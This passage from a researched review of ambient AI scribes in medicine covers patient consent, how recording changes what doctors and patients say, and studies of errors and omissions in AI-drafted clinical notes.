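A better test would build on the questionnaire. Patients would first tell researchers in confidence about their drinking, drug use, mood and safety at home. The researchers would then randomly assign each visit to have a scribe or not, and ask patients afterwards which of these things they had told the doctor. If patients with a scribe had left out more, the scribe would be the likely cause. Patients would have to agree in advance to either kind of visit, and the most worried would decline, so the test would miss them. UCLA Health has completed a study of how scribes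 affect patients' experience, but its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), lists no results.

### Pausing, choosing and asking

Patients can usually stop a recording. *Digital scribes*, from the Australian regulator, the TGA, says they may withdraw consent at any time and ask the clinician to keep the record another way. Healthwatch wants clinicians to respect requests to switch the scribe off for sensitive topics, but points out that some patients won't feel able to ask and may not raise the topic at all. Asking for a pause also shows that the patient has something to hide. Doctors could avoid this by pausing the recording for every patient before certain questions, such as whether they feel safe at home.

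Pausing the recording keeps a patient's words from the company, but the doctor can still include them in the note, writing from memory. A pause is enough for a patient who dislikes being recorded, but one who fears immigration officers or in-laws also needs to know what the doctor will write down. Deleting recordings quickly has the same limit. UC Davis Health (2025) reports that UC Davis deletes its recordings within 10 days and chose suppliers that use only domestic servers. These measures address worries about leaks and stored audio better than worries about the note.

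Some doctors choose whom to record. Clinicians in the New York study relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients wouldn't like the scribe. This spares those patients an awkward refusal, but such guesses can easily become stereotypes. Several of the Dutch GPs and patients expected older people and people from other cultures to be less comfortable, yet the interviews showed no such differences. Patients who aren't recorded may also get a doctor who looks at a keyboard. The safety-net doctor drgigimagan wants safety-net clinics to keep their scribes, because better-funded health systems already have them, and to train clinicians in when to pause them.

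Lawrence and colleagues recommend that clinics tell patients about the scribe before the visit and ask again just before recording. They also suggest letting patients accept a scribe for routine visits and refuse one for mental health visits. Nearly all the patients in their study wanted to know how the clinic used the audio, where it went and who could hear it. Clinicians were less keen because they had little time, and one had found that asking made some patients suspicious.

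Whether more information reassures people depends on what it contains. In the Healthwatch poll, 63% said they would be more comfortable with a scribe if someone explained how their data would be used. In New York, a fuller explanation cut consent by about a third. The British respondents were probably imagining a reassuring explanation, while the New York patients read one that mentioned a company.

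Fuller consent will therefore probably lead to fewer recorded visits. Doctors will have to write more notes themselves, but patients who refuse recording can still speak freely. In Gerke and Simon's case, the patient had already refused on the form. If the doctor had accepted that and typed the notes, the patient could have asked about the mushrooms.

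## How the consultation changes for the patient

The main argument that scribes are good for patients is that a doctor who isn't typing can look at them and listen. But doctors who narrate may give some of that attention to the microphone. Researchers have looked for the effect by timing visits, tracking where doctors look and surveying patients. Most studies found a small improvement or no difference, but they rarely examined what anyone said.

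### Twelve doctors in the Netherlands

The Dutch study by van Linschoten and colleagues is the broadest. It followed twelve GPs, some still in training, who had never used a scribe. An observer timed their work for two days, or three half-days, while they wrote notes as usual. The doctors then had two weeks to learn a Dutch scribe, Juvoly QuickConsult, before the observer returned on the same weekdays to time them again. Between December 2024 and July 2025 the researchers observed 535 consultations, 264 before the change and 271 after it.

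With the scribe, doctors spent 43 seconds less on the note per consultation, counting the time spent waiting for the draft, correcting it and copying it into the patient's record. Consultations were about a minute shorter, but the margin of error just included no change, and the difference shrank when the researchers adjusted for patients' reasons for coming. Some of the difference may also be due to the observer, because all 12 doctors worked without the scribe first, and visits in the Ohio study were longer on the first observed day.

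The researchers suggest that doctors may have used the saved seconds to ask more questions and explain more. But a few GPs said they used to type while patients undressed for an examination and now spent that time waiting.

Patients filled in a questionnaire about the visit, and none of its five scores differed significantly between the periods with and without the scribe. The communication score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.11 points higher with the scribe, with a margin of error from 0.09 lower to 0.33 higher. A large average change in either direction is unlikely, although many patients did not answer.

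With the scribe, the treatment plan in the notes was 57% longer and the patient's own account 15% longer. A researcher counted the relevant facts in each note and found 12% more about the complaint, such as where it hurt and when it began, and 18% more about the plan. But there were 20% fewer facts from the physical examination and from measurements such as pulse and temperature, which the study groups under "symptoms". Almost all the GPs said the scribe did not summarize the examination correctly, so they typed that part themselves. The researchers attribute this to doctors not describing their findings aloud in enough detail.

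Most of these doctors had therefore probably not changed how they talked very much, so their patients had little new to react to. The unchanged questionnaire scores are weak evidence about how narrating affects patients.

The researchers also interviewed all 12 GPs and 48 patients. Most patients saw no difference in how their doctor behaved, mainly because the doctor had always paid attention to them. Almost all the GPs agreed, since they had hardly typed during consultations before. Some patients felt they got more attention, and a few noticed more eye contact. They thought this made it easier to get to the core problem.

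Most GPs and patients thought a scribe could make it harder for someone to talk about domestic violence, addiction, sexually transmitted diseases or mental health, even though most patients did not feel inhibited themselves. People may overestimate how much others mind, or may not want to admit to an interviewer that they would hold back. A few patients who already struggled to talk about psychological problems thought it might become slightly harder. The researchers suspect that the scribe affects only a small group of people who already had trouble speaking up.

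One GP was less inclined to make small talk because the AI scribe's drafts were less accurate when the conversation strayed from the main topic. But one of the psychiatrists whom Bokhari and colleagues studied in Dubai felt free to joke with a patient about her career because there were no notes to take, and most of the Toronto-area doctors liked being able to let a conversation wander. The difference may come from the products, since doctors have no reason to avoid chatter if their scribe reliably leaves it out. When a doctor stops making small talk, patients may not notice, and they are unlikely to know why.

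Another GP said that writing the summary had been part of thinking a case through. Some colleagues felt that they thought in a more structured way with the scribe and could check the draft's accuracy with patients.

All 12 doctors wanted to try a scribe, and they were fairly young and good with computers. Few of their patients came from deprived areas, and most of those interviewed were well educated and had a Western background. The researchers note that poorer patients may trust AI in healthcare less, so the study probably missed many of the people most likely to be uneasy.

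### Eye contact in Singapore

The clearest gain for patients comes from the Singapore hospital that built Note Buddy. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers sat in on 169 consultations with nine specialists, who each held one clinic with the scribe and one without it. The observers timed how long the doctor looked directly at the patient, which was 69.6% of the consultation without the scribe and 77.1% with it. Eight of the nine doctors looked at their patients more with the scribe.

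Consultations lasted about 11 minutes either way. On these averages, doctors looked at the patient for roughly 8.4 minutes instead of 8.0. They spent 4.5 minutes per patient at the computer instead of 5.3, including time before and after the visit.

These doctors had an average of 21 years in practice, and each had used the scribe for at least 30 notes in the previous three months, so they were likely to get more out of it than beginners would. They also chose which of their clinics would use the scribe. The same observer sat in on both of a doctor's clinics, which should cancel out some of the observer effect, but everyone in the room knew when the scribe was on.

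Interviewers questioned 39 patients straight after a visit in which the doctor used an AI scribe. Twenty-seven agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, and none said the scribe made them uncomfortable. But the interviews took place in the clinic, and doctors could exclude patients they considered unsuitable, such as someone who had just received a poor prognosis.

### What larger surveys found

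*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, has the strongest design because it assigned doctors at random. The 238 doctors were assigned to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes for two months. Those assigned to Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while those assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no significant time. Both scribe groups reported somewhat less strain. The published results cover only doctors' time, their wellbeing and their opinions of the software.

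UCLA's study of patients' experience, which still seems to be unpublished, is meant to fill the gap using surveys that patients routinely complete after visits. According to ISRCTN, patients are asked whether the doctor explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time, and the researchers would combine the four answers into a score from 0 to 100.

The results, when they appear, may understate the effect of a scribe. The main analysis compares all the patients of doctors who received a scribe with all the patients of doctors who did not, but those with a scribe used it in only about 30% of visits. If a scribe raised the score by three points in the visits where it was used, the average for the whole group would rise by only about one. The researchers also plan to look separately at the doctors who used their scribes most. Those doctors may differ from the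 rest in other ways, such as how well they already got on with patients, so that comparison would lose much of the benefit of randomisation.

The largest published comparison of patients' answers comes from Emory University in Atlanta. *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (Patel, Stout and colleagues, 2026) analysed surveys from 8,120 outpatients in early 2025. It compared six aspects of the visit, including communication, attention and how well patients understood their health information. The only significant difference was that patients whose doctor used a scribe had 13% higher odds of being more satisfied with the time the doctor spent with them, although the paper's conclusion describes this as attention. Even if the scribe had no effect, six independent comparisons would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result. The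 doctors also chose for themselves whether to use a scribe.

Other surveys asked whether the doctor listened. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, which covers a network of emergency departments, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening when the clinician used an AI scribe, compared with 76.6% otherwise. Patients were no more likely to recommend the department, and crowding or staffing could have affected the scores. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports no overall change in patient satisfaction at one medical group. Doctors who used the scribe most scored slightly better for listening, but the increase was not significant.

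*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports on an Australian trial that gave 100 clinicians at a Gold Coast hospital service an AI scribe for 16 weeks. The clinicians used it in 7,499 consultations, but only 22 patients returned a survey. About two-thirds of those patients said the clinician had spent more time speaking directly to them and less time looking at the screen than at earlier visits. Thirteen of the 22 thought the scribe had improved the visit. The clinicians gave out the survey link themselves, so they may have offered it mostly to patients who seemed content.

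One Australian doctor valued the scribe most in conversations about domestic violence, because it allowed better eye contact while capturing the details. People in the British poll were least comfortable with a scribe in these same conversations. A patient may welcome the doctor's full attention and still worry about the recording.

Improvement is also hard to measure with surveys when patients are already very satisfied. *Influence of Scribes on Patient-Physician Communication in Primary Care Encounters* compared visits with and without a human scribe and found no difference. But 21 of the 34 patients had rated their doctor "Excellent" on all 14 questions, so a scribe could hardly have raised their scores.

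### Less typing, more speaking for the record

These results are compatible if a scribe frees attention in one way and uses some of it in another. How much it frees depends on how much the doctor used to type in front of the patient. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine family doctors in Toronto with researchers playing the patients. During each conversation, the doctors typed for more than three minutes without a scribe and not at all with one. The Dutch GPs said they barely typed while patients were talking, so a scribe could free little extra attention for their patients. This may be why the Singapore study found a gain in eye contact and most of the Dutch patients noticed no change.

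Nobody seems to have timed how long doctors spend speaking for the record, but it probably takes less time than the typing it replaces. The narrated knee examination described earlier has 32 words and takes about 13 seconds to say. But it also takes some effort to choose the words and remember what to correct later. Toronto-area doctors told Huang and colleagues that a scribe let them watch patients' faces more closely, though some of them also described this extra work.

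The benefits and drawbacks of recording probably come at different points in the visit. Doctors are most likely to type while a patient explains the problem, so recording lets them look at the patient more then. They narrate mostly during the examination, when their hands are too busy to type. A patient might feel that the doctor listened better at the start but talked more strangely later, or might understand the examination better because the doctor described it. A single rating for the whole visit would not show these differences.

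In the Toronto simulation, doctors took 209 seconds to finish the note after the conversation when they used a scribe, compared with 155 seconds when they didn't, though the difference was not quite significant. In a busy clinic, the extra time could make the next patient wait longer, which a survey of the patient who has just left wouldn't show.

### Why the comparison visits are recorded too

The measures in these studies would each miss something about how people talk.

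| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing by an observer | Less typing, or a longer or shorter visit | Whether doctors spend the saved time on the patient or on speaking for the scribe |
| Share of eye contact | Whether the doctor looks at the patient or elsewhere | Whether the doctor is listening |
| Patient questionnaire | A clear change in whether patients feel heard or rushed | Small changes when most ratings are already high, and anything patients didn't notice |
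| Interviews | Unusual effects and people's reasons, such as the GP who made less small talk | How common an effect is, and habits people are unaware of |
| Contents of the note | Which facts reached the record | Whether a missing fact went unsaid or the scribe dropped it |
| Coded sound recordings | How often people ask questions, describe findings or respond to worries | Gestures, and how people talk when nobody is recording |

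The best way to study changes in talk is to record it, so researchers comparing consultations with and without a scribe have to record both. They can then compare a visit that a scribe records with one that a researcher records, but not with an ordinary visit that nobody records.

Any effect that a scribe shares with a research recorder will not show up in this comparison. If patients say less about their drinking whenever something is recording, they will do so in both kinds of visit, and the scribe will seem to make no difference. The research recording can also hide a benefit of the scribe. *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients* reports that most home-care clinicians said audio recording by itself hardly affected how they talked to patients, but some said it made them "slow down", and others made more effort to draw patients into conversation. If the research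 recording already makes doctors more attentive, a scribe has less room to improve their attention. The observers in the Dutch and Singapore studies could have had the same effect on the times and eye contact they measured.

Earlier studies of tape recorders and observers mostly found small average effects on doctors, so a comparison with other recorded consultations should be good enough to show whether doctors describe more of a knee examination aloud. The same comparison is much less reliable for showing whether patients hold back, since patients may be wary of any recorder.

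Comparing recorded visits can also separate the effect of being recorded from the effect of relying on the recording. Murray and colleagues filmed all their simulated visits with four cameras. The scribe ran in every visit, but doctors typed their own notes in half of them and used its draft in the other half. What they said aloud mattered for the note only when they used the draft, so if they described more findings in those visits, the cameras alone could not explain it. However, the researchers analysed the films only for tasks such as typing and scrolling. The visit with typed notes also came first in each pair, so practice could affect the comparison.

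A randomised test of withholding, with a questionnaire after each visit, could also show how much the research recorder affects patients' answers if researchers taped only some visits. If the answers were the same with and without taping, comparisons based on recorded visits would be easier to trust.

Duke University's *Ambient Digital Scribes Populating Clinical Notes* comes closest to comparing the conversation itself with and without a scribe. Clinicians in North Carolina would record four visits on each of two days, making the first recordings before they received a scribe. Researchers would count how often patients asked questions and how often clinicians responded with empathy when a patient gave them an opening. For example, if a patient says that waiting for a scan is frightening, a clinician can acknowledge the fear or just ask for the date of the scan. The researchers would also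 count reflective statements, which show that the clinician has been listening, and measure the length of the visit.

These counts would be more informative than a satisfaction score, but they could include things doctors repeat for the scribe's microphone as signs of listening. A researcher could reasonably count the reply about the "medial left knee" as a reflective statement, so a scribe might increase the number of such statements. Patients might still feel that the doctor was listening, and the plan includes a survey of how empathetic they found the clinician. The study also had no comparison group that went without a scribe throughout, so other changes over the same months could affect the results.

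According to Syfrah (2024), a website that tracks clinical trials, the study ran from September 2024 to January 2025 and enrolled 261 people. Almost two years later, Duke does not seem to have published what the recordings showed. Results from the larger trial it belonged to have appeared in *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), in which 160 clinicians used two scribes in turn. Clinicians reported less burnout with both and were more satisfied with one of them, but the reported results cover clinicians' experience and time, not their conversations with patients.

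If Duke still has the recordings, researchers could also use them to measure narrating, which was not part of the plan, and to check whether any increase in reflective statements came mostly during the examination.

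## What the changed talk does to the record

A researcher who checks a draft note against a recording of the visit can find the scribe's mistakes, but not anything that went unsaid. When a patient has stopped taking a medicine but admits only to missing a few doses, even a draft that matches the recording misleads the next doctor.

The same can happen when an interpreter speaks for the patient. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits that contained 20 interpreting mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in relaying the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in relaying the clinician's. The clinician's own words were presumably on the recording in the language of the note, so the software could use them. For the patient's words it relied on the interpreter,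 so when the interpreter made a mistake, a note that followed the interpretation accurately was wrong about the patient.

### Two ways to score a draft note

Suppose a visit contains R relevant facts, meaning everything the doctor or patient said, saw, felt or already knew that belongs in the note. They say S of those facts aloud, and N of the spoken facts reach the draft correctly. There are then two ways to score the draft:

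- transcript score = N ÷ S
- visit score = N ÷ R

The transcript score measures how well the scribe handled what it recorded, and the visit score measures how much of the visit reached the draft. A simple equation connects them:

visit score = transcript score × (S ÷ R)

The last term is the share of relevant facts that anyone said aloud. It depends on the people in the room, and it is the term that changes when they narrate or withhold. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

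| | Relevant facts | Spoken | Noted | Transcript score | Visit score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual talk | 20 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 55% |
| Doctor narrates | 20 | 17 | 15 | 88% | 75% |
| Patient withholds | 20 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 45% |

When the doctor says five more findings aloud, the scribe drops two facts instead of one, so the transcript score falls even though the note gains four facts. When the patient leaves out three things, the scribe records everything that remains, so the transcript score is perfect but the note is the worst of the three notes. A hospital that chose a product by transcript score alone could end up with the one patients trust least.

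The visit score also has a weakness, because it treats all facts as equal. Suppose the doctor says five more findings aloud and the patient leaves out three things. If 13 of the 14 facts they now speak reach the note, the transcript score is 93% and the visit score is 65%, both better than with usual talk. But if the five findings are normal and one of the three missing facts is heavy drinking, the note is longer and less useful. Neither score falls when a note contains false statements or clutter, so a draft that reproduced the whole conversation word for word would have a transcript score of 100%.

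Researchers can count S from a recording, but R is much harder to count because somebody has to know what else belonged in the note. Most use a clinician's note as a substitute for that knowledge. *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies published up to February 2025, ten of which compared drafts with clinicians' own summaries. None of the studies used an established validation method or included the patient's perspective. A clinician's note can include things the clinician saw and didn't say, but not things the patient kept back.

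### How much never reaches the microphone

Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, came closest to measuring both scores. They recorded 45 sessions of physical, occupational and speech therapy at a rehabilitation hospital and broke the therapists' own notes into 862 claims. Five language models judged whether the transcript supported each claim, and by majority vote it did not support 475 of them (55%). Therapists usually have no reason to say aloud what they observe, such as how a patient walks or how much help the patient needs to stand up.

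The best of the three models the researchers compared in this way recovered 64% of the claims the transcript supported, which is roughly a transcript score. It recovered about 39% of all the therapists' claims, which is roughly a visit score. It also recovered 17% of the unsupported claims, partly by inference and partly, it seems, because the judges had mislabelled some. The share was 8% for claims all five judges agreed were unsupported.

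Rehabilitation is an extreme case. On a public set of simulated medical consultations, the same model recovered 83% of the claims in the experts' notes, because almost everything in those notes came from the dialogue. Tests on simulated visits can therefore make a scribe's notes look much more complete than they would be in a real examination room.

In a second experiment, reported in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten pharmacists wore camera glasses while they interviewed people playing patients about their medicines. Google's Gemini model then wrote up 100 of the interviews twice, once from video with sound and once from sound alone. It got 98% of 2,160 details right with video and 81% without. For the strength and form of each medicine, such as a 145 mg tablet, it got 97% right with video and 28% without, since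 the label was visible on video and people often didn't read it out.

That gap varied by pharmacist, from 35 to 85 percentage points. Pharmacists who read more of the label aloud would have had a smaller gap, but the researchers could not tell whether this explained the differences. They also refined the model's instructions using video, which may have put the sound-only version at a disadvantage. Still, the result shows how much a person might have to say aloud to make up for a missing camera.

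### Counting errors in draft notes

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), a senior doctor turned transcripts of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A junior doctor and a researcher playing the patient then read each script aloud to two commercial scribes. Of the 44 draft notes, 31 (70%) contained at least one error. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Because the visits were scripted, almost every relevant fact was spoken aloud, so these omissions were failures of the software rather than gaps in the talk.

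In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 doctors at UC Davis to rate AI-drafted notes from their own visits in July and August 2024. The doctors found omissions in 18% of 356 drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real content that was misplaced or misattributed in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it.

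In this study, an omission was anything the doctor would have written without the scribe, whether or not anyone had said it aloud. The figure is therefore closer to a visit score than Biro's is, but it depends on what the doctors remembered, typically about four hours after the visit, and excludes anything patients hid from them.

Omissions were the most common error in both studies and in most others in which people reviewed the drafts. But in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the most current test, only 23% of confirmed errors were omissions, fewer than wrong statements (33%) or additions (29%). The study ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. AI models proposed possible errors in the 565 notes, and two models then checked the proposals, with instructions to reject any error they could reasonably dispute.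 Even so, 31% of the notes contained at least one confirmed error.

Some of the additions arose because the scribes in the study had no access to a patient record and filled in missing names, sexes and dates. When Fox and colleagues excluded these additions, 25% of notes still contained at least one. Other additions would be just as likely in a real clinic. Two of the three scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, including a call in which the doctor had said they couldn't examine the patient.

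The standard for confirming an error affected the result more than anything else the researchers varied. The same model confirmed 9% of the proposed errors under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes the researchers rechecked contained an error. Two clinicians upheld nearly all the confirmed errors they were shown, but they also considered the rejected ones genuine, so the strict count is probably too low. Fox works for Composo, which develops AI evaluation tools and so has an interest in the subject.

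Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15% of notes, close to the 18% that the UC Davis doctors reported, although the two studies used different methods. Omissions may be about equally common in both studies but make up a smaller share of the errors in one because its reviewers looked harder for other kinds.

Automated checks may also miss omissions. The same team, Fox, Markham and colleagues, tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They took accurate notes and either deleted one fact or added or altered one, then asked language models to score the original and damaged versions against the transcript. The models gave the damaged note a lower score 79 to 94% of the time when it contained something false, but only 50 to 63% of the time when something was missing, where chance would give 50%. A missing fact leaves nothing in the note for the model to look up. Results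 improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but this method still can't find a fact that nobody spoke.

Doctors omit things too. Fox and colleagues found that clinicians' own notes averaged 10.7 significant discrepancies with the transcript in one public collection of mock consultations and 7.1 in another. Omissions were the most common kind, although a doctor can have good reasons to leave a detail out. When Memon and colleagues had 18 pairs of real notes rated on a five-point scale, the scribe's drafts were more thorough than the clinicians' notes (4.56 against 3.94) and slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83). Fox and colleagues also cite a larger comparison of 11 scribes and 18 human note-takers, in which blinded raters preferred the human notes on every measure. It is still unclear whether scribes lose more of a visit than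 a busy doctor does.

### Thinking aloud and mixed-up speakers

Some of the errors Fox and colleagues found suggest that saying more aloud has its own risks. In one consultation, the clinician said a heart tracing still had to be arranged, but the note recorded it as done that day. In another, the clinician offered the patient a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. A third clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace, but two of the products recorded that the patient had received the splint.

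Doctors who explain their reasoning aloud for the scribe say more provisional things, such as "we could try a brace, or maybe rest it first", which the software has to distinguish from settled findings such as "no swelling". Narrating an examination therefore probably helps the record more reliably than narrating a decision. Kuhn also lists keeping a statement that the speaker later corrected among the usual faults of scribes. Doctors can reduce the risk by clearly stating their decision at the end.

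Scribes also attribute remarks to the wrong person. In the UC Davis pilot, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's, and another presented the doctor's comment about a side effect as the patient's own complaint. One clinician interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had seen a spouse's transplant listed in the patient's history. Other drafts included a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy, after a nurse came in with a question.

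Studies seldom report misattributed remarks separately, so it is hard to say how often they occur. The UC Davis survey put them in the same category as irrelevant remarks, so they account for some unknown part of the 9.3%. The problem gets worse with several speakers. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played recordings of four simulated visits to six scribes and rated two of the scribes poor at handling more than two voices. Narrating doesn't solve this problem, but naming the person does, as in "your wife's left leg", because the software can't pick up a glance at the wife.

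### Patients whose words the software gets wrong

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. This is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in a transcript that a person has checked. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes a 2020 test of five companies' systems, in which the average rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so it came from how the software processed the sound of their speech.

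Home visits by nurses are closer to an ordinary consultation. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues tested transcription software on such visits (*Decoding disparities*, 2024). According to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, the median word error rate with one Amazon system was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. These are general-purpose systems from several years ago, and current scribes may do much better. The language model that writes the note can also correct some misheard words from context. None of these results shows how many more errors end up in Black patients' notes.

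If a system makes more transcription errors for some patients, their transcript scores would be lower even if they spoke as openly as everyone else. If they also hold back because they trust recording less, both the errors and the holding back lower their visit scores. Patients can try to compensate by speaking more carefully, as many African American users of voice assistants do, but they can't see whether it worked.

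A word error rate also shows little about which words are wrong. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) examined the speech of 13 young British men with regional accents and found that errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most of the substituted words changed the meaning. In 57 of 69 stretches that the researchers couldn't make out, the software supplied words anyway. The transcript score misses such errors because it checks a note against the scribe's own transcript. If the software has written "now swelling" for "no swelling", a note that reports swelling passes the check.

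### Lay words and clinical words

Some doctors use clinical terms in front of patients so that they won't have to replace lay words in the AI's draft note. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that doctors make few such replacements. It compares the draft and final versions of 71,173 sections of notes by 241 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used a scribe called Abridge between December 2023 and April 2025.

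The researchers used a dictionary of about 71,000 pairs of lay and clinical terms. They counted a replacement only when a lay term disappeared from a section and its clinical partner appeared there for the first time. For example, clinicians replaced "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" and "sugar" with "glucose". Such replacements occurred in only 5.8% of sections and accounted for about 1.2% of the lay terms that clinicians deleted. Most were in the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and plan.

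The clinicians mostly cut terms rather than replacing them. Between draft and final note, the number of lay terms fell by 28% and the number of clinical terms by 29%, probably because the drafts contained more of both than the clinicians wanted. The 1.2% figure for replacements is an underestimate, because researchers could not have detected a replacement if the clinical term was already elsewhere in the section. But the true figure would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that clinicians mostly cut.

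This suggests that doctors can usually say "high blood pressure" to a patient without harming the record. The study doesn't prove this, because the researchers compared only texts and couldn't tell whether a clinical word in a draft came from the doctor or the software. Some drafts may have needed few replacements because the doctor had already used clinical terms.

Replacing a word usually leaves the scores unchanged, though it can lose a detail, as when "flu shot" becomes "vaccine". Deletions can be more serious. A deleted phrase might have been a repetition or the only record of how the patient described the illness, and both are counted the same way.

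### Stories, silences and "uh-huh"s

Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh argue in *Beyond productivity* (2026) that AI scribes are most likely to lose the patient's story. Medical Economics summarizes their review in *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). The scribes' notes leave out patients' values, worries and experience of being ill, along with the chat at the start of a visit, from which a doctor can learn a great deal. The transcripts omit silences, which can mean hesitation or discomfort. Speech recognition often drops or garbles sounds such as "um", "hmm" and "uh-huh".

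The evidence for these points varies, but the one about small sounds has been measured. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports tests in which Google and Amazon systems misrecognised clinically important sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) in over 90% of cases. A patient who answers "uh-uh" when asked about chest pain has given a pertinent negative, but the scribe may have no answer to record.

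The software drafts the note from the words spoken, so a silence can be left out. Suppose a doctor asks a woman whether she feels safe at home. She looks at the phone on the desk, waits four seconds and says "yeah". The draft reads "Feels safe at home", and the transcript gets a perfect score for accuracy. The doctor saw the hesitation and can add it, but has to remember it and decide whether the patient would want it in the record.

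The claim about lost stories has the weakest support. Seuren and colleagues searched three databases, screened 1,333 results and kept 27 articles, only 13 of them empirical studies. They acknowledge that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating scribes, treats the loss of patients' narratives as a plausible hypothesis to test, not an established harm. Durham University describes an essay in *The Lancet* that makes a similar case to the Edinburgh review. The essay calls scribes "narrative technologies" and compares them to another clinician in the room, who makes selections and brings assumptions, rather than to a stenographer. That describes what the language model does well, but it isn't evidence that the result is worse than a typed note.

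Doctors' own notes have always left out most of the conversation. The therapists whom Hossain and colleagues recorded wrote about one word for every thirteen spoken. Scribes' notes are usually longer, and in Massachusetts they described more psychiatric symptoms than notes by doctors alone. The Dutch notes gained facts about complaints and plans but lost examination findings. These results suggest that a scribe can preserve more of what a patient says but still miss how they say it. The scribe now makes the first selection, so the doctor starts from a draft that has already lost the small talk and the pauses, instead of deciding what to leave out while looking at the patient.

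### When a scribe changes the talk it is judged on

Machine-learning systems are usually trained and tested on data they did not influence. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the term "performative prediction" for cases where a system does influence the data. Traffic apps are an example, since drivers crowd onto the road that the app predicts will be empty.

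In the usual case, a developer tries to minimise the average loss, a number for how bad the system's output is:

risk(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D

Here θ stands for everything the scribe learned in training, z is one visit together with the note it ought to produce, and ℓ is the loss on that visit. D describes which kinds of visits occur and how often, and E means the average over them. Performative prediction makes one change:

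performative risk(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

D(θ) describes the visits that occur when people use that scribe. Changing θ therefore changes both how well the scribe writes up a given conversation and the conversations themselves.

If the company then retrains the scribe on recent visits, it chooses the next version like this:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ(now))

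Doctors adapt to each new version of the scribe, the company retrains it on the adapted talk, and the cycle repeats. The process may settle at a stable point, where retraining brings no further improvement because the scribe already suits the talk it prompts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches such a point if the loss has a simple enough shape and people's behaviour changes only a little when the system does. Large language models may not meet the first condition. A stable point also may not be the best one. A scribe might work well for doctors who describe everything aloud and poorly for anyone who stops, and if its training data came only from the first group, retraining would not reveal the problem.

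The problems the company can notice depend on which loss it uses. If the loss is 1 minus the transcript score, the invented visit in which the doctor narrates has a loss of 12% and the one in which the patient withholds information has a loss of zero. If the loss is 1 minus the visit score, the losses are 25% and 55% respectively. A company that released two versions and kept the one with the lower transcript loss could keep the one that made patients more guarded.

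Doctors' corrections are another measure that companies can collect automatically. At UC Davis, the supplier reported that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 15% of drafts untouched. Doctors make fewer corrections if the software improves, if they speak more clearly for it, or if they stop reading closely. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that nobody would read the fiftieth note attentively after 49 perfect ones.

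Studies of scribes support only half of this loop. Clinicians told researchers, including Huang and colleagues, that mistakes in the scribes' drafts led them to speak more explicitly or to ask patients to. This evidence is mostly self-reported, and nobody has used it to measure how much a particular scribe changes the way people talk.

The other half of the loop would require companies to train their scribes on conversations that had already changed. This is plausible because the supplier in the New York study reportedly let its product team study transcripts, and Wachter expects scribes to improve as their makers accumulate data. But none of the error studies followed a product through retraining, so the complete loop is still a hypothesis for scribes. Biro, Ha and Fox all gave several scribes the same scripts or recordings, which made the comparison fair but meant the scribes could not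 affect the talk. Fox and colleagues could not find out which version of each product they had tested.

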